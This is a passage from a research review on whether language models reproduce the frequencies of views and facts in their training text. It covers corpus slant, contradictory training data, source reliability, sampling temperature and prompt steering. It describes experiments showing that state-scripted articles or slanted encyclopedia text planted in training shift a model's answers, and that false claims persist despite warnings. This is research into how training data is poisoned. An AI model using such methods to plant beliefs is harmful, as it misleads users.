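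Ceron and colleagues also checked the sources of documents. They matched web addresses to 94 large US news outlets and found that 80% to 86% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. Much of this share reflects the list itself, since 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning. The check shows that the corpora do not favour the right-leaning outlets on the list, but it shows little about the blogs and forums that make up much of the web.

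All six datasets still seem likely to skew left, because the known errors on partisan documents mostly miss left-leaning text. The narrow confidence intervals greatly understate the uncertainty about the size of the skew.

### Scoring the models and the documents

The team measured the models' views with 239 statements from voting advice applications, websites that match voters with parties, in seven European countries. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counts as support for a larger welfare state. Each statement had six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. The team combined these with 12 prompt instructions and sampled each combination 30 times at a temperature of 1, which gave 2,160 answers per statement and over half a million per model.

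The researchers averaged the answers into a score for each of eight policies: an expanded welfare state, environmental protection, a liberal society, an open foreign policy, free-market economics, law and order, restricted migration, and restrained public spending. A score of 1 means the model always supports the policy, and −1 means it always opposes it.

Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each document supported or opposed each policy. The corpus's score for a policy is (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O is the number of opposing ones. If 600 documents support a policy and 400 oppose it, the score is 0.2, regardless of the number of neutral documents. A model that supports the policy in 60% of its answers and opposes it in 40% also scores 0.2. Frequency matching predicts that the two scores will be equal.

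Ceron and colleagues report that the Olmo base model's scores correlated with those of its two pretraining datasets at r = 0.92 and 0.91. After two successive stages of post-training, the model's correlations with the new training text were 0.96 and 0.93. Falcon 2, also a base model, correlated with RefinedWeb at 0.88. Pythia's correlation with the Pile was 0.66, which is not statistically significant. The often-repeated average of 0.88 covers seven comparisons, five of which involve Olmo 3.

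On these figures, the association is already present in two of the three base models, so post-training cannot be its only source.

### What the correlation supports

Each correlation rests on eight points, one per policy, so even the significant ones are imprecise. Falcon's interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

The choice of policies also makes a high correlation easy to get. Support is the left-wing position on four of them (welfare, the environment, a liberal society and an open foreign policy) and the right-wing position on the other four. If a corpus and a model both lean left, both will tend to have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest, which is enough to produce a strong correlation.

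Suppose a corpus scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 on the first four policies, and a model scores 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. On the other four, both have the same numbers with a minus sign. The correlation is 0.89, almost exactly the study's average. Reversing the signs of both sets of scores on the last four policies, so that a positive score always means "left", reduces the correlation to zero. The model leans left, as its corpus does, but the corpus scores don't predict on which policies the model leans further left.

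In the real data, law and order had the weakest scores in nearly all the corpora and nearly all the models. This suggests that the strength of a corpus's lean, as well as its direction, carries over to the model to some extent, though the evidence comes from only one of the eight issues.

The four pretraining corpora also resemble one another closely, with scores that correlate at 0.96 on average, although different teams assembled and filtered them. Ceron and colleagues take this to mean that curation has had little effect on a corpus's political direction. The similarity also makes it hard to infer that a model's own corpus caused its views, because the model will resemble the other models' corpora too. For example, Olmo's base model correlates at 0.92 with Dolma 3, which correlates at 0.96 with RefinedWeb, Falcon's corpus. Given those two figures, the Olmo model must correlate at 0.75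 or more with RefinedWeb.

Pythia is an exception, resembling its corpus (the Pile) far less closely than Falcon resembles RefinedWeb. Pythia even slightly supports restricting migration, which the documents in the Pile tend to oppose. The pattern of views in the two corpora can't explain this difference, because their scores are almost perfectly correlated (0.997). A more likely cause is that Pythia gave many invalid answers, so its scores are mostly noise.

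A better test would use the issues on which corpora differ. The Pile and RefinedWeb differ significantly from Olmo's two pretraining datasets in the strength of their political leanings on foreign policy and free-market economics. If training text shapes the answers, models trained on these corpora should differ in the same way on those issues. The study's correlations don't isolate this effect.

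### Why a high correlation is not frequency matching

A correlation ignores both the overall level of the scores and their spread. In the following invented example, four models answer questions on three policies:

| | Support for policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Correlation with corpus | Average total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 60% | 50% | 40% | | |
| Model A | 60% | 50% | 40% | 1 | 0 |
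| Model B | 90% | 50% | 10% | 1 | 0.20 |
| Model C | 51% | 50% | 49% | 1 | 0.06 |
| Model D | 95% | 85% | 75% | 1 | 0.35 |

All four models' outputs correlate perfectly with the balance of views in the corpus, but only model A's match it. Model B's outputs exaggerate every majority, model C's show almost no preference, and model D's favor a policy that most of the documents oppose.

Olmo's checkpoints lean the same way on each issue at every training stage, but by different amounts. The base models' scores are generally weak, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to base models' difficulty in following instructions. A score near zero may therefore come from a model that agrees with half the wordings of a statement and rejects the other half, rather than from one that has learned an even split of opinion. The scores don't separate these two cases, so even an exact match between model and corpus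 would be hard to interpret.

Another study appears to contradict the finding that base models already lean left. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave questions from a US election survey to the base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They took each model's most frequent answer to each question over ten runs and placed the models on the same scale as the human respondents. In the 2022 survey, strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. The base models scored within about a point of people who identify with neither party, except Llama, at −1.73. The post-trained versions clustered around −2.75. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that these leanings do not come mainly from the pretraining data.

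The two results are easier to reconcile than this conclusion suggests. Aldahoul and colleagues measured how far left a model stands, which a correlation does not capture because it depends only on the pattern across issues. Their standard prompt also asks the model to pretend to be a US voter. If a base model uses this as evidence about who is writing, it should answer like US voters, who are near the centre on average, even if its corpus leans left. Post-training also relies on training text, and the example responses for Olmo 3 were the most one-sided of the six datasets. A shift to the left at that stage may therefore also reflect the text the model was trained on.

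*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) likewise compares models before and after post-training, and argues that post-training introduces bias about geopolitical events. If so, the link between pretraining text and answers may be weaker for judgements about particular conflicts than for broad domestic policies. The direction in which post-training shifts answers is a separate question from how much it narrows their range.

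### Experiments that change the training text

Because corpora are often similar, researchers can train copies of one model further on different texts and compare the copies. In influential early work from 2023, Feng, Park and colleagues traced political bias in models to the political content of their pretraining text. More recent experiments match the texts more carefully.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, worked with Llama 2 13b, a Meta model that had seen relatively little Chinese. They trained copies of it on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of three kinds:

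- newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled media, with the same mix of topics and dates;
- random pages from the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open web corpus, excluding documents of the first two kinds.

Every copy then went through standard post-training in English. The researchers asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China and compared its answers with those of a Llama model that had only had the post-training. A result of 50% would mean that the extra Chinese text had not changed how favourable the answers were to the Chinese government.

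After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text moved the answers in the same direction, but less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages answered that it is, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

The unscripted articles are the important comparison because they cover the same events in the same language, and the state controls their publishers too. The extra effect of the scripted articles must therefore come from how the scripts present the events, not from additional Chinese text or political news. The effect also survived post-training, so post-training does not simply overwrite what the model learned earlier.

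Frequency matching concerns the text relevant to a given context, so a few thousand articles can shift a model's outputs even though they are a tiny fraction of the whole pretraining corpus. For a model trained on little Chinese, 6,400 articles may be a large part of its Chinese-language text about Chinese politics. Consistent with this, the effect was strongest for questions in Chinese, weaker in Japanese and Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese, and still present in English.

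The shares in ordinary web text also vary by topic. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX shared long passages with state-coordinated media. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, so the overall figure is a poor guide to what a model learns about Xi Jinping. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most were copies elsewhere on the web.

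The effect may also have been large because the articles came at the end of pretraining, with only the English post-training afterward to dilute them. The same articles scattered through the original corpus might have had a smaller effect. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the experiment approximates the training of commercial models.

Commercial models showed a consistent pattern. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. On other subjects, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. This fits the experiment but can't establish the cause, because language is correlated with other influences. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's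 region affects the choice of training text, the supported languages and the moderation rules all at once.

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison focused on American politics in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They trained copies of two Qwen3 models on either the Wikipedia or the Grokipedia versions of the same 52,304 encyclopedia entries. Grokipedia is written by xAI's models, and other researchers have found it to be to the right of Wikipedia. Simulated users then argued with each copy for five turns, and the researchers recorded how often the copy accepted or amplified a user's argument.

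With the smaller model, the copy trained on Wikipedia was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one. For the copy trained on Grokipedia, the difference was −1.2 points. With the larger model, the difference was 8.6 points for the Wikipedia copy and 0.1 for the Grokipedia copy. Both copies were trained on articles about the same subjects, so a different choice of topics can't explain why their results differ. The two encyclopedias may still differ in style as well as politics, and how often a model accepts a user's argument is not the same as the view it gives when asked.

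Together, these experiments show that changing the slant of the text changes the slant of the answers, which the correlations could not establish. The measures show the direction of the change better than how far opinion moved. A more favourable answer in 80% of comparisons could mean many small shifts or a few reversals, and the experiment with encyclopedias counts reactions to arguments rather than measuring opinion directly.

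Neither experiment varied the mix of views. Each copy received text of one kind, and Waight and colleagues changed only the number of documents. To test frequency matching for opinions, researchers would need to train copies of a base model on text that supports a policy in, say, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the relevant documents, with everything else the same. They would then measure how often each copy's answers support the policy. If the models match frequencies, the share of supportive answers will be close to the share of supportive documents. If they exaggerate majorities, 60% support in the text might produce 90% support in the answers. The test is easier with invented facts, since a researcher can write both versions of a fact and control how often each one appears.

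## Which answer a model gives when its training text contradicts itself

An experiment with contradictory training text can also show whether the model favours the truth, if the question has a right answer, such as a mathematical problem, rather than being a matter of opinion. The training objective does not favour correct answers, since it weights right and wrong answers in the corpus equally.

Researchers call a contradiction within the training text an intra-memory conflict, to distinguish it from a clash between what a model has learned and what its prompt says. Few have studied it. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) lists many studies of clashes with the prompt but only two notable earlier ones on contradictions within the training data. One of the two found that models are less certain about disputable facts than about settled ones. Which answer a user sees depends on how often each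 version occurs in the training text, whether the errors agree with one another, what the documents reveal about their source, and the sampling temperature.

### The more frequent version

Models recall common facts better than rare ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated how often each fact in a multilingual test set occurs in a model's pretraining text, and found that the link between frequency and recall appeared early in pretraining and grew stronger. But this result concerns whether a model can produce a fact at all. To find out which of two contradictory versions a model gives, a researcher has to control how often each one appears in the training text.

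Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on mathematical problems with correct and incorrect solutions. In one series of runs, the errors followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c, and the proportion of wrong solutions varied. These are the results for the smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters:

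| Wrong solutions in the corpus | Problems on which the model rated the wrong solution likelier |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% |

The right-hand column gives the share of problems on which the model rated the wrong solution more likely, so the 72% in the second row doesn't show that the model exaggerated a 60% majority. If the model had given the wrong solution a probability of exactly 60% on every problem, the column would read 100%. The 72% shows that the model's probabilities varied from problem to problem, but not what they were on average. So the model usually favors the more frequent version, whether or not it is true, but this experiment doesn't show whether its probabilities match the frequencies in the training text.

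### Why comparing two answers misleads

The usual test on contradictory data, shown in the table, compares the probability a model gives the correct answer with the probability it gives one wrong answer, and counts how often the correct one is more probable. This is fair if the error can take only one form, but if it can take several, a model can pass without favouring the truth at all.

Suppose that half the solutions to a problem are correct, and that the other half are divided equally among five different errors. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct solution 50% of the time and each error 10% of the time. The correct solution is five times as likely as any single error, but the model still answers wrongly half the time. With N kinds of error, each has probability 0.5/N, so a researcher who scores the model by comparing the correct solution with a single error can raise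 the score by adding more kinds of error.

Krestnikov removes this effect by adding up the errors:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ_i P(false_i))

The sum runs over every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written for the problem, an average of 12 per problem. The main corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. In one problem, the expression 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. A random error might change the last step to 2x + 11, while the false rule for brackets always gives 2x + 5.

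Every problem has one correct and one wrong solution in the corpus, so a model that matches the corpus frequencies and has no preference for the truth would give the correct answer 50% of the time. This null value doesn't depend on how many other errors are possible, because none of them occur in the corpus.

### Random errors and consistent errors

The first three result columns in the next table show three ways of scoring the same models, which were trained on random errors. The last column shows the share for models trained on consistent errors, where each problem has only one possible wrong solution.

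| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Share against the one error in the corpus | Problems on which the correct solution beat that error | Consistent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

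An 86-million-parameter model gives the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when the competing errors are random, 9 points more than frequency matching predicts. The excess is 28 and 37 points on the two other measures, but these overstate it. The model has not memorized which of a dozen possible errors it saw for each problem, so it spreads probability over all of them, and the one error that the researcher checks gets only a small share.

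The low shares of the smaller models do not mean that they favour errors, because a small model that is bad at arithmetic will score below 50% even if it has some preference for the truth. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no wrong solutions in the corpus, the largest gave the correct answer 99.7% of the probability, but the smallest gave it only 64.1% and put the rest on wrong answers it had never seen. On a second corpus, in which each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, the largest model scored 59.4%, and the preference for correct solutions was already visible at 12 million parameters.

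When the errors were consistent, models of every size showed no preference between the correct and wrong solutions. The shares of 43.5% to 48.8% are a little below the null value because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to have higher probability. For problems whose two solutions had the same length, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%. A false rule that applies every time is as easy to learn as a true one, and once a model has learned both, favouring either would not improve its predictions.

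More errors lowered the correct share, but by less than frequency matching predicts. When each problem came with one, two or four random errors, frequency matching predicted correct shares of 50%, 33% and 20%, and the largest model's shares were 56%, 45% and 36%. These figures come from only two runs, and Krestnikov takes them to mean that the preference for correct answers survives additional noise, not that noise strengthens it.

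The result for consistent errors also held on ordinary prose. In paragraphs from Wikipedia, Krestnikov replaced every name of a person, place or organisation according to one fixed list, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. After training on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs, the models rated the original likelier in 46% to 49% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. (The corresponding test with random replacements can't be interpreted, because there are far too many possible wrong paragraphs to add up.)

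If larger models behave the same way, scattered mistakes should do less damage than consistent ones. People who misremember a date tend to give different wrong dates, while copies of a mistaken encyclopedia entry all give the same one. Scripted newspaper articles like those in Waight and colleagues' experiment also resemble consistent mistakes, since many documents present the same events in the same way.

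### Errors that a model can predict

The contrast between random and consistent errors doesn't show which aspect of consistency matters. To test this, Krestnikov kept the set of possible errors fixed and changed only how each one was selected. In one condition, the wrong solution added one of ten fixed amounts to a product, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined the amount. If a last digit of 7 meant adding 12, for example, 37 × 4 would come out as 160 instead of 148. A model can learn this rule from examples. In other conditions, the amount depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, or on the sum of all the numbers in the problem, which none of the models learned.

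These tests used larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and problems that were absent from training:

| How the corpus chose the error | Correct share (null value about 50%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By the sum of all the numbers (never learned) | 53.2–56.1% |
| One consistent rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| By the sum of two or three digits | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.1–44.7% |

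The correct share falls as the error becomes easier to predict from the problem. It is about 5 points above the null value with random errors and about 7 points below it with the one-digit rule.

These models still favour the correct solution over the particular error that the false rule selects, giving it about 65% of the probability when the two are compared. Together, the two averages put very roughly a quarter of the probability on the selected error and a third on errors that the rule would not have produced for that problem. The models may simply have been less certain of the arithmetic. The corpora in the different conditions also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at them. Krestnikov could not settle this afterwards, because the remaining outputs contain only ratios of probabilities and the models had been deleted.

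One consistent rule was an exception. It added the same fixed amount to the first multiplication in every problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solution still got 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, although the correct and false solutions were almost the same length. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Models can therefore favor the correct solution even when the false rule is consistent, and nobody can yet say for which consistent rules this happens.

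The paper's title refers to an explanation that its later experiments failed to support. Predicting a text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. One correct method accounts for all the correct solutions, while random errors have to be stored separately, so a model that compresses its corpus might favour the truth because it takes less space to store. If so, the model should favour the truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe.

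Krestnikov now presents compression as the motivation for the work and withdraws the claim to have measured it. Two experiments had seemed to confirm its role. In the first, drawing the corpus's errors from two false rules instead of one raised the proportion of problems on which the correct solution won from 47% to 79%. The correct solution's share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the whole rise came from dividing the errors between two forms. In the second, a single false rule required storing 1, 4, 16 or 64 different constants. The correct solution's share against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against all possible errors was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%.

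The work is a single-author preprint on small models, trained mostly on artificial mathematics. Even the finding about random errors depends on the set-up. When the test problems were absent from training, the 86-million-parameter model fell below the null value, and at around 415 million parameters one architecture scored 56.8% and an older one 51.2%. The argument against pairwise tests is more reliable than any of these percentages because it is arithmetic and applies to models of any size.

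### Learning which source to follow

Nothing in these mathematical documents indicated who had written them. Real documents contain many clues about their authors, and a reader who finds two birth dates for the same person would usually trust an encyclopedia over an anonymous forum post. A few experiments from 2023 and 2024 tested whether models also learn to favor sources that seem more reliable.

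In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions ("xyz" is Cleopatra) and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters, each standing for a different source. The answers always agreed with the definitions from one source and never with those from the other. In a second stage, the model trained on new definitions from both sources, without questions.

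When the team then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had come from the reliable source. The strings had no meaning of their own, so the difference must stem from the first stage. It was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. In a test that asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did even better on definitions from a third source it had never seen before, and this result remains unexplained.

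In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained a base version of GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots by two invented publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, which never agreed on what a chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unsourced descriptions that matched one of the two publications. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

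| Unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that followed TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Both publications had described each of the 20 chatbots, so frequency alone can't explain why the answers followed one of them. In the last row neither publication was more reliable, and the 60% is probably chance or a slight preference for one of the names. The test measured only what the model could recall, and early results were inconclusive when Berglund and colleagues asked the model to behave like the chatbots, following the more reliable description.

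This is less of a departure from frequency matching than it may seem. The model had to produce a description without a source, and descriptions of that kind in its training text usually agreed with TechNews, so predicting what such text says is enough to produce the result. However, a model that matched frequencies and sampled at a temperature of 1 would follow TechNews in about 75% of its answers in the third row, so 92% looks more like choosing the likelier version most of the time.

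Style can also indicate the source. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, with one set of facts in the style of a newspaper, for instance, and the other in the style of a novel. They then checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability. Each side had only one version of each fact, so errors split among several versions could not distort the comparison.

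The newspaper version won 63.9% of the time against the novel and 60.7% against social media posts. Newspapers and scientific reports were about even, and correct spelling beat poor spelling 59.5% of the time. These rates varied widely by kind of fact. Against the novel, the newspaper version won 80% of the comparisons for birth dates but 55% for employers. It won just as often when the test sentences were written like a novel. Another English model and two Chinese ones showed the same preferences to varying degrees.

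Li and colleagues suggest that models learn in pretraining which kinds of text, including formal text, tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they added more biographies, written in a neutral style, that supported one version or the other. The preference for newspapers disappeared when both versions had equal support, and reversed when the novel's version had nine supporting biographies for every one supporting the newspaper's. When issues of an invented newspaper below number 1,000 agreed with the other text and later issues did not, the model could learn that pattern too. These results come from further training on artificial biographies. They show that agreement with other text can create or remove such a preference, but not that the original preference arose that way.

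In all three studies, the model can judge a source's reliability only by whether the rest of the training text agrees with it. If most of the corpus repeated a falsehood, the same process would teach the model to discount the sources that got it right. Determining whether clues to reliability also lead a model to represent a truthful persona requires examining its internal activations.

### Warnings that models ignore

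More recent experiments show that models are poor at using a direct statement that a source is wrong. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that described a false claim and flagged it as false, and the models came to treat the claim as true. According to a news report on the study, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this happened even when the documents repeated the denial many times or were attributed to a debunked conspiracy website. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran was a champion sprinter, and the models then predicted that he would easily beat a user who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds.

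*Believe It or Not* (2025) similarly reports that a Llama model trained on machine-written documents learned their false claims, even though, when asked, it rated many of the documents as very likely written by a language model. So a model may be able to recognise a dubious source when asked about it, without that recognition affecting what it learns.

These results contradict the earlier ones less directly than they seem to. Krasheninnikov, Berglund, Li and their co-authors trained their models on many examples in which other text supported one source's claims and not the other's. A warning attached to a claim provides no such examples, and unless the documents also state the true version, they give the model no alternative to the false one. When Mayne's team added specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner of the race, the average rate at which the models believed the claims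 fell, but only to 39.9%.

The form of the warning may matter as well. In informal experiments posted on the forum LessWrong, the user gabeorosan found that plainly stating that a document was false had little effect, while attributing it to a known fiction author or quoting a credible expert who denied it significantly reduced belief in it. Ordinary text contains a lot of fiction under novelists' names and many experts correcting errors, but few documents that assert at length something they have labeled as untrue. If models learn from their corpus how much weight to give a text, familiar kinds of warning should work better. The experiments are too preliminary to establish this.

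Models face a related choice when the contradiction is in the prompt, as when a search tool returns conflicting pages. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open models favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim reversed this preference, so frequency could outweigh the source here too. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found no model that consistently favoured the more reliable of two conflicting sources. The order of the sources also affected some models. With a page from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and one from Reddit, Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate when Britannica came first, and GPT-4o when it came last.

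### Low temperature as a majority vote

The factors described so far affect the probabilities a model learns. The temperature changes how the software uses those probabilities to choose an answer, and it can make a model more accurate than any of the people who wrote its training text.

Suppose that three experts each know a different subject. Each is always right within their own subject and picks one of ten possible answers at random outside it, so each is right 40% of the time across the three subjects. A model that matches the frequencies of their combined answers gives the correct answer a probability of 40% on every subject. One third comes from the expert who knows the subject, and the rest comes from the other two guessing correctly. Sampled at a temperature of 1, the model is therefore no more accurate than any one expert. But each of the nine wrong answers has a probability of less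 than 7%, so a model that always picks the most likely answer is right every time.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove general versions of both results. If every expert is equally likely to have supplied any given answer, a model that samples answers in the proportions the experts give them can't outperform the best expert, because its expected score is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature amounts to taking a vote among the experts, and the winning answers can score better on average than the best expert's when the experts make different mistakes.

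The researchers tested this on chess by training models with 50 million parameters on game records from the website Lichess. They limited each model to games by players below a certain rating. The training text contained only the moves and result of each game. The researchers then rated the models by their results against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither outplayed the best players in its training data. Lowering the temperature raised the weakest model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this if most players usually find a reasonable move and blunder in different places.

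The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think these players' moves were not varied enough for a vote to help, and they found that the variety of moves in common positions fell as the rating limit rose. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only three models to compare. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states the underlying condition more exactly. The experts' errors must be uncorrelated, because if all the players fall for the same trap, the vote goes to the losing move.

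The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. At a temperature of 0.25, the software raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales. With a correct answer at 40% and two different errors at 30% each, this gives

0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴) = 0.0256 / 0.0418 ≈ 61%.

If everyone who is wrong makes the same mistake, the correct answer faces a single error at 60% and falls to 0.0256 / 0.1552, or about 16%. The table adds the case of the three experts. The correct answer starts at 40% in every row:

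| Wrong answers | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine errors, 6.7% each | 40% | 80% | 99% | 100% |
| Two errors, 30% each | 40% | 47% | 61% | 100% |
| One shared error, 60% | 40% | 31% | 16% | 0% |

(The proofs in *Transcendence* use a slightly different formula for temperature, which would give other values in the middle columns but the same result near zero.)

These figures assume that each answer is a single token. When answers are longer, the model still chooses one token at a time, so errors that begin with the same word have their probabilities added together. Suppose the correct date is 3 May and the two common errors are 4 June and 9 June. If the model writes the month first, it begins by choosing between "May" at 40% and "June" at 60%, and the correct answer falls to 16%.

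Krestnikov's models did better when the errors in their training text disagreed with one another. When the largest of the original models always chose the most likely next token, it solved 53% of new problems after training on random errors but only 36% after training on consistent ones. The gap was already present at 12 million parameters (47% against 32%), where the correct share showed no sign of a preference for the truth. The vote can therefore recover correct answers without such a preference, as long as the errors disagree.

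Opinions have no correct answer for the same operation to recover. A 60/40 split becomes about 84/16 at a temperature of 0.25, which makes a modest majority look like a consensus. The operation can also turn a minority into a majority. Suppose that 40% of writers want to keep a tax, 30% want to abolish it and 30% want to replace it. If the model chooses among these three positions at that temperature, its answer will be "keep" 61% of the time, although 60% of the writers want the tax gone. If the question offers only "keep" and "don't keep", the answer will be "keep" 16% of the time at the same temperature.

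## How prompts select among viewpoints

A new prompt can produce a different distribution of answers, while temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution a prompt produces. If the words of a prompt serve as evidence about who is writing, any cue that one group uses more than another should shift the model's stated views. Researchers have tried naming a group or country, telling a life story, switching languages, stating the user's own opinion and supplying arguments. All of these can change the answers, but it is less certain that the new answers resemble the real views of the people concerned, and some of the changes come from the format of the question.

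### Naming a group

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the method that much later work adapts. For each participant in a human survey, they wrote a first-person description from that person's demographic details, then gave it to GPT-3 and had the model complete the same tasks as the participant. They called the result a "silicon sample". They argued that GPT-3 has many biases rather than one, and that a suitable description brings out the bias of the matching group. They named this property algorithmic fidelity and reported evidence for it in three studies, mainly on US politics.

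A silicon sample can also correct for a corpus in which some groups wrote more than their share. Suppose that younger people wrote 80% of the text about a policy, and that 70% of younger people and 30% of older people support it. With no cue, a model that matches frequencies supports the policy 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. If the two groups are equally large in the population, a researcher can describe a younger person in half of the prompts and an older person in the rest, and support falls to 50%. This corrects the relative sizes of the groups, but it can't help if the older people who write online think differently from those who don't.

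The correction also requires the model to have learned each group's views. Santurkar and colleagues tested this by comparing nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 US groups. They turned Wasserstein distance into a score that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the greatest possible mismatch. When the prompt named no group, each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the models was. The models were also not clearly closer to one political camp. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 against very conservative respondents, 0.768 against very liberal ones and 0.792 against moderates.

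The team then tried to steer the models towards the views of 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. The prompt gave the group as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, in a free-text answer to a biographical question, or in an instruction to pretend to be a member. Most models moved modestly closer to the named group's views, but those that had matched some groups better than others still did. The score used whichever of the three prompts worked best on each question, which a user could not know in advance, so it probably overstates the gains.

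This contradicts the findings of Argyle's team less than it seems to. Their tasks included predicting votes, and a model can pick the candidate most members of a group prefer without having learned how the group divides on 500 other questions.

### Naming a country and writing in its language

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, put 2,556 questions from two international surveys to a post-trained Anthropic model. When they asked the questions plainly, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When they asked how someone from China or Russia would respond, the answers became most similar to those of people in that country. But when they translated the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish without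 naming a country, the answers did not become most similar to those of people in Russia, China or Turkey. In Russian, for example, the model's answers remained closer to Americans' answers than to Russians'.

This result doesn't fit well with the theory that models treat a prompt as evidence about its writer. People in Turkey write most of the text in Turkish, so a question in Turkish should be at least as strong a clue about the writer as an English sentence that mentions Turkey.

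Later studies did find an effect of language. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used 144 questions from the World Values Survey, eight models, and ten countries that between them speak eight languages. They used the same score as Santurkar's team. These are the averages over the eight models for two of the countries:

| Prompt | Match with China | Match with Germany |
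|---|---|---|
| In English, no country named | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| In the country's language | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| In English, told to answer as someone from the country | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| In the country's language, told to answer as someone from there | 0.859 | 0.877 |

Switching language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. In these two countries it did about as well as naming the country, although Liu and colleagues conclude that language steers models better than existing methods. Using both gave roughly the sum of the two effects, but each effect is small. On a question with four options, a gain of 0.024 amounts to moving about 7% of answers by one step.

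The designs differ in at least four ways that could explain the disagreement with Durmus's team.

- **The standard of success.** Durmus's team looked at which country the answers resembled most. Liu's team counted any improvement, so a small move towards Russia that left the model closest to the United States would be a success in one study and a failure in the other.
- **How the researchers read the answers.** Durmus's team used the probabilities of the option letters, while Liu's team asked for percentages. Post-trained models often put nearly all the probability on one letter, which leaves little room for a shift to show. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the Anthropic model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, although 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Evidence strong enough to raise an answer from 50% to 73% would raise this one only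 from 1.35% to 3.6%.
- **The models.** The earlier study had one model from 2023, trained mostly on English. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5, one of the older models in the later study, also moved closer to China and Germany.
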